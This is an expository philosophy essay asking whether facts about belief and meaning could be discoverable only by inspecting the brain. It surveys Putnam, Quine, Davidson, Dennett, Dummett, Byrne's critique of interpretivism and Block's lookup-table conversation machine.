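# Could facts about meaning or mental content be discoverable only by inspecting the brain?

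## What would it mean for a thought to be discoverable only from the brain?

Philosophers of mind and language disagree about what determines the content of a person's thoughts. Some hold that whatever a person means or believes must show in what they do, or would do in other circumstances. Others hold that meaning and belief also depend on how the brain is organised, so two people could behave alike in every situation and still think different things. If the second view is right, an investigator could watch and question someone for a lifetime without establishing what that person believes, and would have to examine the brain to find out.

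The behavioural view was once much bolder. Around 1930, the positivist philosophers of Vienna held that all talk about minds can be translated into talk about actual or potential behaviour. Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, pointed out that nobody had ever carried out the translation, and that by his day no philosopher would accept the claim in its old form. A more modest claim is still held, that actual and potential behaviour settles the facts about the mind even though mental words can't be defined in behavioural terms.

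### Contents, attitudes and thoughts

The content of a thought or sentence is how it represents the world, which determines the conditions under which it is true. For example, the belief that there is milk in the fridge has the content that a particular fridge contains milk. The belief is true if that fridge contains milk and false otherwise. Someone else might hope or doubt that there is milk in the fridge, which would be a different state with the same content. Philosophers use the term "propositional attitudes" for states of believing, wanting, fearing or doubting that something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) characterises belief as, roughly, the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. Most such beliefs are mundane, and a person can be thinking about only a few of them at once.

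The difference between standing beliefs and occurrent thoughts matters to anyone hoping to find beliefs in the brain. A woman who bought milk this morning has a standing belief that it is in the fridge, which she keeps even while she sleeps. When she fills the kettle and it crosses her mind that there is milk, she has an occurrent thought with the same content. An occurrent thought is an event, so a recording of brain activity might catch it. A standing belief, if it corresponds to anything in the brain, would have to be a lasting trace that is inactive for most of the day. Some beliefs may have no trace of their own for a search of the brain to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. Hardly anyone has considered this, but everyone would agree at once. Some theorists call it a tacit belief, meaning one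 that people can easily derive from other things they believe.

### Four bodies of evidence about the milk

Suppose Nora believes that there is milk in her fridge. An investigator could use four kinds of evidence: what she does, what she is disposed to do, her internal organisation, and her surroundings and history.

Actual behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. Nora makes tea, goes to the fridge without hesitating and takes out a carton. But people act on only a small share of what they believe. In *Interpretivism*, Alex Byrne describes a walker who glimpses a rabbit in tall grass, gives no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. The walker briefly believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but moved exactly as someone who had missed it would. Behaviour can also suggest a belief that the person doesn't have. In another of Byrne's examples, a man looks at a cup, says that there is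 a cup on the table and reaches for it when the tea is ready, but he privately thinks the cup is a clever illusion and wants to hide this.

Unlike someone who missed the rabbit, the walker would have reported the sighting if he had met a rabbit hunter on the path a minute later. This is a fact about his behavioural dispositions, which are facts about what a subject would do in a given situation, whether or not it arises. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, writes a disposition out as a set of conditionals, perhaps an infinite one, each pairing an input with the output that the subject would produce.

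In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2000) lists some dispositions that go with believing there is beer in the fridge. The believer is disposed to say that there is beer in the fridge, to look there when she wants one, and to offer one to a thirsty guest. Each of these holds only if other things are equal. A man who is stingy with his beer may offer it to nobody, and nobody would infer that he does not know it is there. What people do also depends on their desires and other beliefs, so no single conditional about what Nora would do depends on her milk belief alone. The investigator has to consider the whole pattern of her dispositions at once.

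Schwitzgebel's list also includes private dispositions, such as to feel surprise at an empty shelf or to say silently to oneself that there is beer. These need not show in outward behaviour, so they do not count as behavioural dispositions here. A philosopher can therefore hold that believing is just having certain dispositions and still deny that every belief must show in behaviour.

Internal organisation covers the states and causal steps inside Nora that lead from input to behaviour. These include whatever changed in her brain when she put the carton away, whatever brings it back at teatime, and the way it combines with her wish for tea. Many internal differences have no obvious bearing on what someone thinks. Block imagines Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of humans but whose psychology is engineered differently. The difference might resemble that between a reasoning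 machine that operates directly on English sentences and one that first translates them into an artificial language with simpler rules. Block thinks it would be crude human chauvinism to deny the Martians intelligence on that ground. So anyone who inspects a brain to find out what its owner thinks needs some account of which internal differences matter.

Surroundings and history matter because they help determine what a belief is about. Imagine that Nora has an exact duplicate in a matching kitchen in another town, and that someone has finished the milk in the duplicate's closed fridge. The two women are identical inside and would do the same things. Yet Nora's belief is true and her duplicate's is false, because each woman's belief is about her own fridge, the one she has been opening and filling. Philosophers call content wide if it depends partly on surroundings, and narrow if the subject's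 intrinsic properties fix it entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes that it is controversial whether any content is narrow.

### Fixing the facts and finding them out

People often confuse the question of what makes it the case that Nora believes there is milk in the fridge with the question of how anyone could find out that she does. David Lewis kept these questions apart when he set himself the problem of deriving the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. He was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how an investigator might discover Karl's beliefs.

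The answers can differ because people often learn that something is so from evidence that does not make it so. In Putnam's example, doctors recognised polio by its symptoms, but after the discovery of the virus they concluded that some patients with every symptom had not had polio. The symptoms were good evidence, but a case counted as polio because of what caused them. Personality traits seem to work differently. If a man is outgoing in every situation he meets and would be outgoing in every other, it is hard to see how a brain scan could show that he was not an extravert.

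Philosophers disagree about which of these models fits belief. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, representationalists identify beliefs with representations in the mind that help to cause behaviour, while "superficialists" identify them with patterns of dispositions and compare them to personality traits. Much of the dispute about the brain is over whether believing is more like having polio or more like being an extravert. In either case, behaviour is the evidence people ordinarily use to tell what someone believes.

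### Hidden in practice and hidden in principle

Some beliefs are hidden for ordinary reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet, and a person who has recently become paralysed. An observer may learn nothing about what either believes. Still, the Muscovite would speak up if the political climate changed, and the paralysed person would take an umbrella on a wet day if the paralysis healed. In each case, someone who has the belief would behave differently from someone who lacks it, but only in situations that nobody can bring about.

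Putnam imagined an "X-world" whose inhabitants hide more thoroughly. They feel pain and dislike it, but for ideological reasons they suppress every sign of it and even pretend not to know the word. By hypothesis, no overt behaviour distinguishes them from people who have never felt pain. Some behaviourists would call this story untestable and therefore absurd, but Putnam answered that "we might examine their brains". His example concerns a sensation, and what holds for pain may not hold for belief. The X-worlders' resolve also might not survive every possible situation. If it would ever give way, their case differs from the Muscovite's only in scale.

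The weak thesis is that some mental contents are, in practice, accessible only through the brain. The thoughts of a conscious patient who cannot move or signal would be an example, provided that decoders work well enough. Decoders are statistical models that predict from brain recordings what a person perceives, says or thinks. A behaviourist can accept the weak thesis, since differences in content could still correspond to differences in behaviour that happen to be inaccessible.

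The strong thesis holds that two subjects could share all their behavioural dispositions, surroundings and history, yet differ in what they think. An investigator could then discover the difference only by examining their internal organisation.

"All their behavioural dispositions" has to mean dispositions to respond to what reaches the senses. If it also included what each subject would do when a surgeon stimulated a particular neuron, nearly any internal difference would produce a difference in dispositions, and the thesis would be trivially false. It would be trivially true if two permanently paralysed people counted as sharing all their dispositions simply because neither can do anything. Block's distinction between a disposition and a capacity helps with this second problem. A paralysed person may lose the disposition to act on a belief but keep the capacity, which shows in what the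 person would do with working muscles. The thesis is interesting when the two subjects match with their bodies in working order.

The strong thesis is also only a claim about what could happen, so a single possible pair would make it true, even if nearly everything that people actually think shows in what they do. Block defends a similar claim about intelligence, which he calls psychologism. He holds that two systems could be exactly alike in actual and potential behaviour while a difference in their processing makes one intelligent and the other not. His claim is about whether a subject thinks at all, while the strong thesis is about what it thinks, so an argument for psychologism would need further steps to support the strong thesis.

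### Supervenience

Philosophers usually put claims of this sort in terms of supervenience. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. Any two canvases that match in every microphysical detail must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, so that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical details. Authorship and price do not, because the copy is not by El Greco and could sell for a different price at Sotheby's.

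Byrne uses "supervenient behaviourism" for the thesis that facts about a subject's mental states supervene on facts about the subject's behavioural dispositions. The case of Nora and her duplicate is a problem for this thesis if the facts about a mental state include which fridge it is about. In a more defensible version, content supervenes on behavioural dispositions and surroundings together. The strong thesis is that this version is false.

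The "can" in the definition may mean that logic allows a difference, or that the laws of nature do. Describing a merely conceivable pair of subjects, alike in behaviour and surroundings but different in thought, gives an argument against supervenience as a matter of logic. The laws of nature might still rule out such a pair, or human brains might be so similar that no two people ever form one. Then the strong thesis would be true in its logical form, but no doctor or psychologist would ever meet a patient whose beliefs could be discovered only by inspecting the brain.

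### Necessary and sufficient evidence

If there are pairs like those the strong thesis describes, brain evidence is sometimes necessary for finding out what someone thinks. That would not settle whether it is ever sufficient. A complete scan of Nora's brain would look just like a scan of her duplicate's, so it could not by itself reveal which fridge her belief is about or whether the belief is true.

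Brain evidence might also be sufficient without being necessary. Nora's brain and body produce her behaviour, so two people with identical brains and bodies will have the same dispositions, though people with the same dispositions may differ inside. Suppose the content of one of her thoughts depends on her dispositions alone. A scientist who knew everything about her brain and body could work out that content by calculating what she would do in each situation, but a patient friend could also learn it by asking her.

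Putnam's discussion of the X-world illustrates a further problem with the word "sufficient". Suppose that instruments record a characteristic electrical spike whenever an ordinary human is in pain, and then record the same spike in an X-worlder. A sceptic can reply that the correlation was established only in ordinary humans, and Putnam concedes that a mere correlation would not be enough. He then imagines brain waves that a fairly simple scheme decodes into coherent English. He argues that spikes could have almost any cause but coherent English could not, and that if the scheme worked on ordinary people, it would be reasonable to trust it on X-worlders. His argument is persuasive, but it relies on having checked the decoded sentences against what ordinary people were thinking, and the obvious way to check is to ask them. Brain evidence could then be sufficient in a particular case, given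 a scheme already checked against people's reports, without being sufficient on its own.

### What depends on the answer

For people, the practical question is whether we could ever be right to trust a brain recording over someone's sincere word and consistent conduct, or could only use it when word and conduct are missing, as with the paralysed patient. The question matters more for other kinds of subject, because we can't assume that their insides resemble ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien of unknown internal makeup who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic activist. If the strong thesis is false, Rudolfo believes whatever a human with his dispositions and surroundings would believe, including that a field goal is worth three points, regardless of what is in his head. If it is true, his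 conduct may not settle what he believes.

Machines raise the same issue. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the older literature credited chess computers and thermostats with beliefs only on the more generous dispositional theories, but large language models might qualify on a wider range of theories if their internal representations are complex enough. Someone who rejects the strong thesis can hope to settle what such a system believes by testing what it does across enough situations, whereas someone who accepts it must allow that a machine could pass every such test and still not believe what a person who gave the same answers believes.

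## Must everything a person means show in behaviour?

The best-known arguments that nothing a person means could be hidden in the brain start from how people learn language. A learner has only what other people say and do to go on. If that is enough for learning what words mean, it seems that everything they mean must show in behaviour. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine based *Word and Object* (1960) on this idea. Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and Michael Dummett each developed something like it, but they differ over what evidence an observer may use.

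### Quine's field linguist

Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of a language that nobody has ever translated. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*), a rabbit scurries by and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess, because that is what she would have said. If she has worked out which of the speaker's words mean yes and no, she can test the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations. He assents when she points to a rabbit of a different colour and dissents when she asks in the presence of an owl.

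The linguist's evidence consists of the speaker's dispositions to assent to a sentence, or dissent from it, under various stimulations. A sentence's stimulus meaning, as Quine called it, is the set of stimulations that prompt either response. He spoke of stimulations, such as patterns of light striking the eye, because he thought science had found that all our information about the world arrives through the sense organs. "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if whatever prompts the speaker to assent to "Gavagai" would prompt the linguist to assent to "Lo, a rabbit".

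A second linguist might translate "Gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", on the theory that these people do not recognise whole objects. Since an undetached part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, every assent that supports the first translation supports the second equally well. Quine held that there is no fact about which of the two the speaker means, so looking inside the speaker's head could not reveal one. In his view, nothing belongs to linguistic meaning "beyond what is to be gleaned from overt behavior in observable circumstances".

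As Byrne sets out the reasoning, behavioural dispositions do not determine what words mean, and nothing else could, so there are no facts about meaning. (Quine also made the stronger claim that not even all the physical facts together determine meaning.) Someone who is sure that "rabbit" means rabbit can accept the first premise but reject the second, and conclude that something besides behaviour must help to determine what the word means.

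### Davidson's radical interpreter

Quine's student Davidson wanted to explain meaning as people ordinarily understand it, whereas Quine had wanted to replace that notion with a more scientific one. Davidson asked how someone could work out what a stranger means, believes and wants all at once, a task he called radical interpretation. Piers Rawling compares it to being stranded on a desert island with another castaway who may or may not have a language. The interpreter looks for a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. For example, "Es regnet" is true when it is raining near the speaker.

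The interpreter's main evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson ruled out starting with detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and concluded that the interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. This is hard because people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. Suppose the castaway holds "Gavagai" true exactly when a rabbit passes. That suggests the sentence is about rabbits only if the castaway has noticed them.

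Davidson's solution was to hold belief fixed and solve for meaning. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely rational and mostly right about her immediate surroundings. The interpreter can then move from "the speaker holds this sentence true when it is raining" to "this sentence is true when it is raining", and revise later where the resulting theory makes the speaker look foolish. On Davidson's view, no one could interpret a speaker without this assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity. As Rawling says, the name is misleading, because the interpreter is not doing the speaker a kindness.

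Holding a sentence true is a state of mind, so the interpreter seems to begin with some psychological knowledge. Kirk Ludwig, who wrote a critical study of Davidson with Ernest Lepore, thinks Davidson meant this knowledge to be an intermediate stage, which the interpreter reaches from purely behavioural evidence. On this reading, she cannot even assume that another person has a mind like her own.

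Davidson also explicitly excluded evidence from the brain. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, quotes his remark that the interpreter "hasn't learned what someone thinks or means by opening up his brain". Davidson limited her to what an observer could see without instruments, which rules out brain scans, precise reaction times and pupil measurements. He held that what such an interpreter, if fully informed, could find out about a speaker's meanings and beliefs "is all there is to learn".

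### Dennett's predictor and Dummett's speaker

Dennett's observer is more like an ordinary person. Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. One can work from its physical makeup or its design, but the machine is too complicated for either to be much use in practice. One can also treat it as an intelligent opponent that thinks, say, that it ought to get its queen out early. He called this third strategy the intentional stance. By 1979 he was claiming that a true believer is simply a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts, and that its beliefs are the ones in the most predictive interpretation.

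Dennett did not always sound so confident that beliefs exist. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote his later sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, though in practice we can't do without talking about them.

Dennett allows much richer evidence than Davidson. Byrne imagines an ideal version of the ordinary observer, who may use anything people would normally treat as relevant, provided that nobody describes it to her in terms of beliefs or desires. She can consult blushes, blinks and films from hidden cameras, and she can know what liquid is in the subject's glass. She could in principle also know some facts about the subject's insides. Byrne mentions Christopher Peacocke's example of a brainless human body that a computer on Mars moves exactly as a person would move. Someone who thinks this body has no beliefs,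 or who has similar doubts about Block's imaginary machine that finds its replies in a lookup table, could add facts about the insides to the evidence. But according to Byrne, neither Dennett nor Davidson thought that an interpreter needs to look inside the head.

Dummett, a British philosopher of language, held that knowing what a sentence means is being able to do something, and that a speaker must be able to manifest this knowledge in using the language. The evidence that a speaker has the knowledge is therefore their exercise of an ability. Martin Stokhof, in notes published with *Triangulation and social externalism* (2015), thinks that Davidson could accept this much, and that he and Dummett really disagree about what counts as manifesting the knowledge.

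One suggestion is that speakers show they know what would make a sentence true by recognising when those conditions hold. That works for "It is raining", but nobody can now observe whether it rained on a certain hill two thousand years ago, or check a claim about all numbers by going through them one by one. Dummett concluded that understanding a sentence is an ability to verify it. Stokhof objects that this step turns a theory of meaning into a theory of knowledge and needs its own argument. He also sees a milder option, in which a speaker could show an understanding of sentences about the past by knowing roughly how historians find things out.

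Even if Dummett is right, his demand covers less than Davidson's claim does, because it is about understanding a shared language. A person could show that she fully understands the word "rabbit" and still keep quiet about the rabbit she has just seen.

### The publicity argument

In 1990 Davidson wrote that meaning is "entirely determined by observable behaviour, even readily observable behaviour". His reason was that public availability is part of what makes something a language. Byrne finds the argument terse and reconstructs it as follows.

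1. If someone speaks a language, other people could come to know that she speaks it and what its sentences mean.
2. People's reasons for thinking that they have understood a speaker rest ultimately on observation.
3. What people observe, when they observe a speaker, is behaviour.
4. So it is possible to learn any language by observing some speaker of it.
5. If observable behaviour did not determine meaning, it would be impossible to learn a language by observing a speaker.
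6. So the observable behaviour of some speaker determines what the sentences of a language mean.

Byrne grants the opening premise for the sake of argument, but Jerry Fodor did not. In a London Review of Books review of a volume of Davidson's essays, Fodor considered Davidson's defence of the premise, that only communication with others provides an objective check on whether someone is using a word correctly. Fodor replied that having no way to check for a difference does not show that there is none. The inference works only if a claim nobody can verify cannot be true, which Fodor denied.

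Fodor also suggested a possible counterexample. A creature might use a language purely for reasoning, and it is not obvious why anyone else should be able to learn that language from outside. His example was the language of thought, a hypothetical system of sentence-like structures in the brain. Its proponents think it is innate, so children's learning English from their parents does not show that this inner language is public. Although the example depends on a disputed theory, it shows that thought is not automatically public just because English is. Davidson did extend the publicity of language to thought, citing the close connections between the two.

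The premise about observation is fairly harmless on its own, but the next one restricts what people observe to behaviour. If "behaviour" includes facts such as Nora offering a guest some milk, which already describes her as intending something, then the interpreter starts with some of her attitudes. If it means only movements and sounds, perhaps with the information that she holds certain sentences true, then Byrne doubts that our understanding of each other rests on it. We see people acting and hear them asserting things. Davidson would have to show that these observations rest on something more basic, and Byrne finds no argument for that.

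The first three premises also fail to establish that languages are learnable. They require that some other person could know what a speaker's sentences mean, and that person must understand the language, but they don't require her to have learned it. We know that humans learn their languages from experience, not from these premises. Even if every language were learnable from one of its speakers, that would not be enough for Davidson's argument, because this speaker might say very little. An interpreter who could learn German from a talkative Berliner might never learn from a quiet one that he speaks German, let alone what he believes.

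Byrne's sharpest objection is to the fifth premise, which he thinks is plainly false. People often learn about things from evidence that does not determine them, as doctors did when they recognised polio by its symptoms. Behaviour could likewise be excellent evidence of meaning without determining it.

Jonathan Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He imagines a philosopher who thinks that beliefs are inner items passing across a private mental stage. This philosopher could agree with everything Davidson says about how an interpreter has to proceed, since the interpreter cannot see the stage. To draw a conclusion about the nature of belief from the interpreter's method, Davidson needs the further premise that, for every possible thinker, some possible interpreter could discover the thinker's beliefs from all of its potential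 behaviour. Ellis points out that some chairs are comfortable without comfort being essential to chairs, and in the same way, the fact that people often understand each other does not establish Davidson's premise.

Some philosophers deny the further premise. Colin McGinn thinks that there could be a person who systematically refuses to let experience shape his beliefs, and that nobody could interpret him. Ellis considers an opposing argument, based on the fact that beliefs explain actions. A person's belief that it might rain helps explain why he takes an umbrella. His belief that Van Gogh was a painter doesn't help explain that, but perhaps every belief would help explain his actions in some situation. This is plausible, but Davidson needs more, because two different beliefs could each explain something a person would do and still explain exactly the same things.

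### Interpretivism and the forgotten rabbit

Byrne's main target is interpretivism, which he finds in both Dennett and Davidson. It holds that someone believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would judge that he does, and that we can know this connection without empirical research. If interpretivism were true, it would support the behavioural view. An interpreter whose evidence consists of behaviour and surroundings would have no reason to interpret two subjects differently if they matched in both. Since, on this view, the subjects believe exactly what she would judge they believe, their beliefs could not differ.

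Some of Byrne's objections apply only to Dennett's observer, who has to watch the subject. There might be a believer who gives off rays that confuse anyone nearby, or one too small to see. Another might believe, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him, but be so perceptive that he would notice any interpreter who turned up. He would then lose the belief, so no interpreter could ever discover it. One repair is to let the interpreter judge only what subjects believe while she is interpreting them. But then the theory leaves out everyone who isn't being observed, and the believer with the rays still misleads her.

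These cases are odd, but the walker who glimpses a rabbit and forgets it is ordinary. Later he may sincerely say that he saw no rabbits. An interpreter who knows only what he actually did will at best be undecided, and might well conclude, wrongly, that he never had the belief. Byrne adds that the walker, who has been thinking about *Word and Object*, might also decide that Quine is seriously mistaken and be too embarrassed ever to show it.

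Looking inside the walker's head might not solve the interpreter's problem. Byrne supposes she knows that an image of a rabbit was on his retina, and even that a light bulb marked "rabbit" lit up in his brain. Those facts may guarantee that he had the belief. But interpretivists say we can know without any research that the interpreter will get the answer right, and we can't know without research that she could read the bulb correctly.

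She would do better if she knew what the walker would have done in other situations, for instance that he would have mentioned the rabbit to a hunter. Byrne sees two difficulties. First, we can't describe those situations to her in terms of what the walker would have believed, because that would assume the kind of fact she is meant to discover. Second, no amount of watching could supply so many facts about what would have happened, so if she had them, she would no longer resemble a person adopting the intentional stance or an anthropologist in the field. Any argument for interpretivism that starts from what those people can do would not apply to her.

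The same example is compatible with supervenience on dispositions. The walker differed from someone who missed the rabbit because he was disposed to tell a hunter about it. The interpreter went wrong because she did not know about that disposition, so the case gives no reason to think that two people with all the same dispositions could differ in what they believe. Byrne says that none of his objections counts against the supervenience claim, but they do remove one way of arguing for it. With both interpretivism and the publicity argument in doubt, a philosopher who thinks that dispositions and surroundings settle content needs some other reason.

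### Why only an interpreter's evidence?

Fodor asked why anyone should expect the facts about meaning to be available to an interpreter. He compared this expectation to that of a philosopher of science who insists that the data needed to explain the origin of the universe must be available to "radical astronomers". The crucial facts might be too distant, too small or too well hidden. Fodor argued that a theory of what words mean is also an empirical theory, and there is no guarantee that it will succeed when limited to a particular kind of evidence.

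Davidson's followers can answer that language, unlike the stars, is a means of communication, and it is hard to see how a speaker's words could serve that purpose if nobody could work out what she meant. That is a fair reply for public languages, but it shows only that people must be able to understand one another somehow. Real people have more to go on than the radical interpreter does. They can normally assume, for instance, that their neighbour speaks the same language.

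Davidson took a weaker position when he replied to Fodor and Lepore in 1994. He said he had never claimed that every language must be open to radical interpretation. He had argued only that natural languages can be interpreted this way, not that this has to be possible. Byrne finds this hard to square with Davidson's other work. Davidson had argued that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, because an interpreter who knew everything about the world would find them so. That argument seems to require every believer to be interpretable. Ellis quotes an equally sweeping claim Davidson made in 1990, "what we could not interpret is not thought". If the 1994 reply is Davidson's considered view, he avoids Fodor's question but has no argument that hidden differences in content are impossible.

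Lepore and Ludwig try to identify how much publicity language requires. They think Davidson relied on the principle that any speaker is interpretable in principle by any other speaker in any environment. Together with the principle of charity, this would imply that meaning includes only what can be recovered from purely behavioural evidence. They propose instead that any speaker is correctly interpretable by some speaker in some environment. This respects the fact that languages are for communicating, and a person would meet the requirement if her family could understand her at home. It does not imply that a stranger could understand her from her behaviour alone, and it leaves room for interpreters to rely on other information.

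Ludwig doubts that the stranger could succeed. When the castaway says "Gavagai", her utterance correlates with the rabbit, but also with other things in the causal chain, such as the light the rabbit reflects. The interpreter could base her theory on any of these. In the interpreter's own language, a sentence about a rabbit and a sentence about light mean different things, so she must conclude that at most one theory is right. If the theories fit all the behaviour equally well, she can't tell from behaviour which, if any, is right.

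Davidson thought such choices were harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ludwig replies that two temperature scales can record the same facts because numbers have more structure than temperatures, which leaves us free to put zero where we like. For the analogy to hold, the interpreter's language would have to draw distinctions that the speaker's language lacks, which is impossible when they speak the same language. Gross is not convinced that a measuring system must be richer than what it measures, so Ludwig's objection may not be decisive.

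Rawling raises a different problem for the comparison with temperature scales. Different scales apply to the same objects, but two interpretations of a person need not agree about which beliefs and desires the person has. One might treat a hand movement as a signal and explain it by what the person wanted to communicate, while the other treats it as a scratch. The two need only share an account of the person's behavioural dispositions. Rawling concludes that if both are correct, and there is nothing more to belief than what they capture, then there are no beliefs. But the principle of charity required the interpreter to assume that the speaker has beliefs and that most of them are true.

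Ludwig suggests dropping the restriction to behaviour and letting interpreters assume that the people they interpret are psychologically like themselves. A castaway who made this assumption would expect her companion to notice rabbits and talk about them, and would pay little attention to theories about reflected light. Behaviour would still be her evidence, but her interpretation would be right only if her companion's mind worked roughly as she supposed. That likeness might consist in shared dispositions or depend on how the two brains are organised.

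## Could two people behave alike in every situation and think differently?

Philosophers have separated shared dispositions from shared organisation by imagining subjects that would do everything an ordinary person would do but work quite differently inside. The best known is a machine that Block described in 1981. He was arguing against an idea drawn from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for, say, an hour and tries to tell which is which. Block thought the most defensible version of the idea was that being intelligent is having the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. By "intelligent" he meant able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than other people.

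Stories like Putnam's X-world do not refute this claim. They show that someone can be in pain without being disposed to express it, and people can also fake pain. But faking intelligence perfectly would seem to require intelligence. Block set out to describe something that could fake it perfectly without having a mind.

### A machine that looks up its replies

A keyboard has a finite number of keys, and a person can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such conversation in which the second party's remarks make sense. They might find it easier to write the replies as one particular person would give them, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

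The machine stores this list. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them. It carries on like this until the hour is up. In a variant, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one to each possible continuation, so the conversations form a branching tree.

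Block roughly estimates the size of the list. The psychologist George Miller calculated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. With 10^15 choices at each of 100 places, the number of strings is (10^15)^100, or 10^1500. Most of those strings wouldn't make sense as conversations, but even a tiny fraction of them would be far too many to store, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

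The branching version is smaller, because only the judge's fifty remarks vary. On the same assumptions, it contains (10^15)^50, or 10^750, complete conversations. This is still an underestimate, because the judge can type nonsense and the machine must be able to answer it. If the judge can use any of the 10^30 grammatical sentences, the total is (10^30)^50, or 10^1500 again.

Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it in the list. The machine can still reply sensibly to anything, so the capacity to do so is not enough for intelligence. An intelligent person could have the same capacity but would differ from the machine in the processing that produces the replies. Block concludes that intelligence depends on this processing, a view called psychologism. He admits that he has not quite shown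 that the machine could match a particular real person, but he thinks the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

Block supports his verdict on the machine with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. People who learn this stop treating his play as a sign of intelligence, and Block concludes that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. He cannot say what kind of processing intelligence requires, only that it must be richer than searching a list. His Martians, who reason by different methods from ours, would still count as intelligent.

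### From typed words to a whole body

Block argues that even a full range of human behaviour would not guarantee a mind, because the trick that works for conversation also works for bodily movement. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, passing on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would deny that the Martians could think merely because their senses work this way. There are finitely many such pictures, so there are finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and store a suitable movement for each.

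In 1983 Peacocke described The Body, a brainless human body controlled by a computer on Mars. According to Byrne's summary, the computer stores a vast but finite number of conditionals, each stating what a typical human with a certain past would do when stimulated in a certain way. Peacocke concludes that The Body has no propositional attitudes and is "just a Martian marionette".

Byrne finds this verdict debatable. He also thinks the scheming Martians and the great distance are misleading. He says that putting a brain-sized computer in The Body's skull should not change our considered opinion about whether The Body thinks. This weakens the comparison with a marionette, because a marionette has a puppeteer who decides what it does, and The Body with a computer in its skull might not. Without a puppeteer, The Body is a human body that looks up its movements, and the case against its having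 beliefs is the same as the case against Block's machine having them.

### Is the machine really mindless, and does it matter that nobody could build it?

The obvious objection is that no such machine could exist. In 1981 Block was reluctant to concede this. He suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the whole list could fit into a space the size of a head. A simpler machine might also do, one that used Basic English, which has only 850 words, and that got bored and misread questions as people do. It might then need only a small store of conversations if the programmers added some conversational tricks. Block later said in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that the full machine is too big to exist and that nothing could search its list in anything like real time.

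Block's main reply is that this does not matter, because the claim that intelligence just is a capacity for sensible replies is about the concept of intelligence, and a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. If someone instead offers the claim as a law of human psychology, Block answers that the machine breaks only laws of physics. A universe with different physics could contain both the machine and people whose psychology was just like ours.

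This is a good defence of the logical point, but it limits the example's use to an investigator. In the actual universe, anything that could converse freely for an hour would have to be doing something other than searching a complete list, so its conversation would be strong evidence about how it works inside. Dennett proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block points out that this definition places a condition on the processing, which means accepting psychologism.

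In *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that its processing is the reason. He argues that its linguistic behaviour already disqualifies it, and that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that "there may be chaos inside" as far as psychology is concerned.

Block designed the machine to type what an intelligent person would type, but its use of language could still differ from a person's, because using language involves more than producing a sequence of words. A child who reads aloud a letter from her grandmother produces sensible sentences without telling anyone anything herself. The machine might be doing something similar, and someone who had watched the programmers could know this without opening the machine. If the objection is developed this way, the machine and the person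 differ in the history of their words, and a behaviourist who already lets history help determine content can accept that.

Block answers this version by saying that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, along with its list. It would then not be repeating anyone's words, and the only remaining reason to deny it intelligence would be how simply it works. This example is even further from anything that could happen, and people may not trust their judgement about it. Still, anyone who agrees that the accidental machine has no thoughts can't explain this by pointing to its programmers, since it had none.

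Other philosophers think the machine would have a mind. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a brain's cognitive properties depend on how its outputs relate to its inputs, not on the wiring in between. In his version of the example, a computer running an enormous set of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain. A signal from the sense organs picks out a row on the open sheet. The second column gives the signal to send to the muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. On Pelczar's view, if this system matched the brain's inputs and outputs, it would have the person's beliefs.

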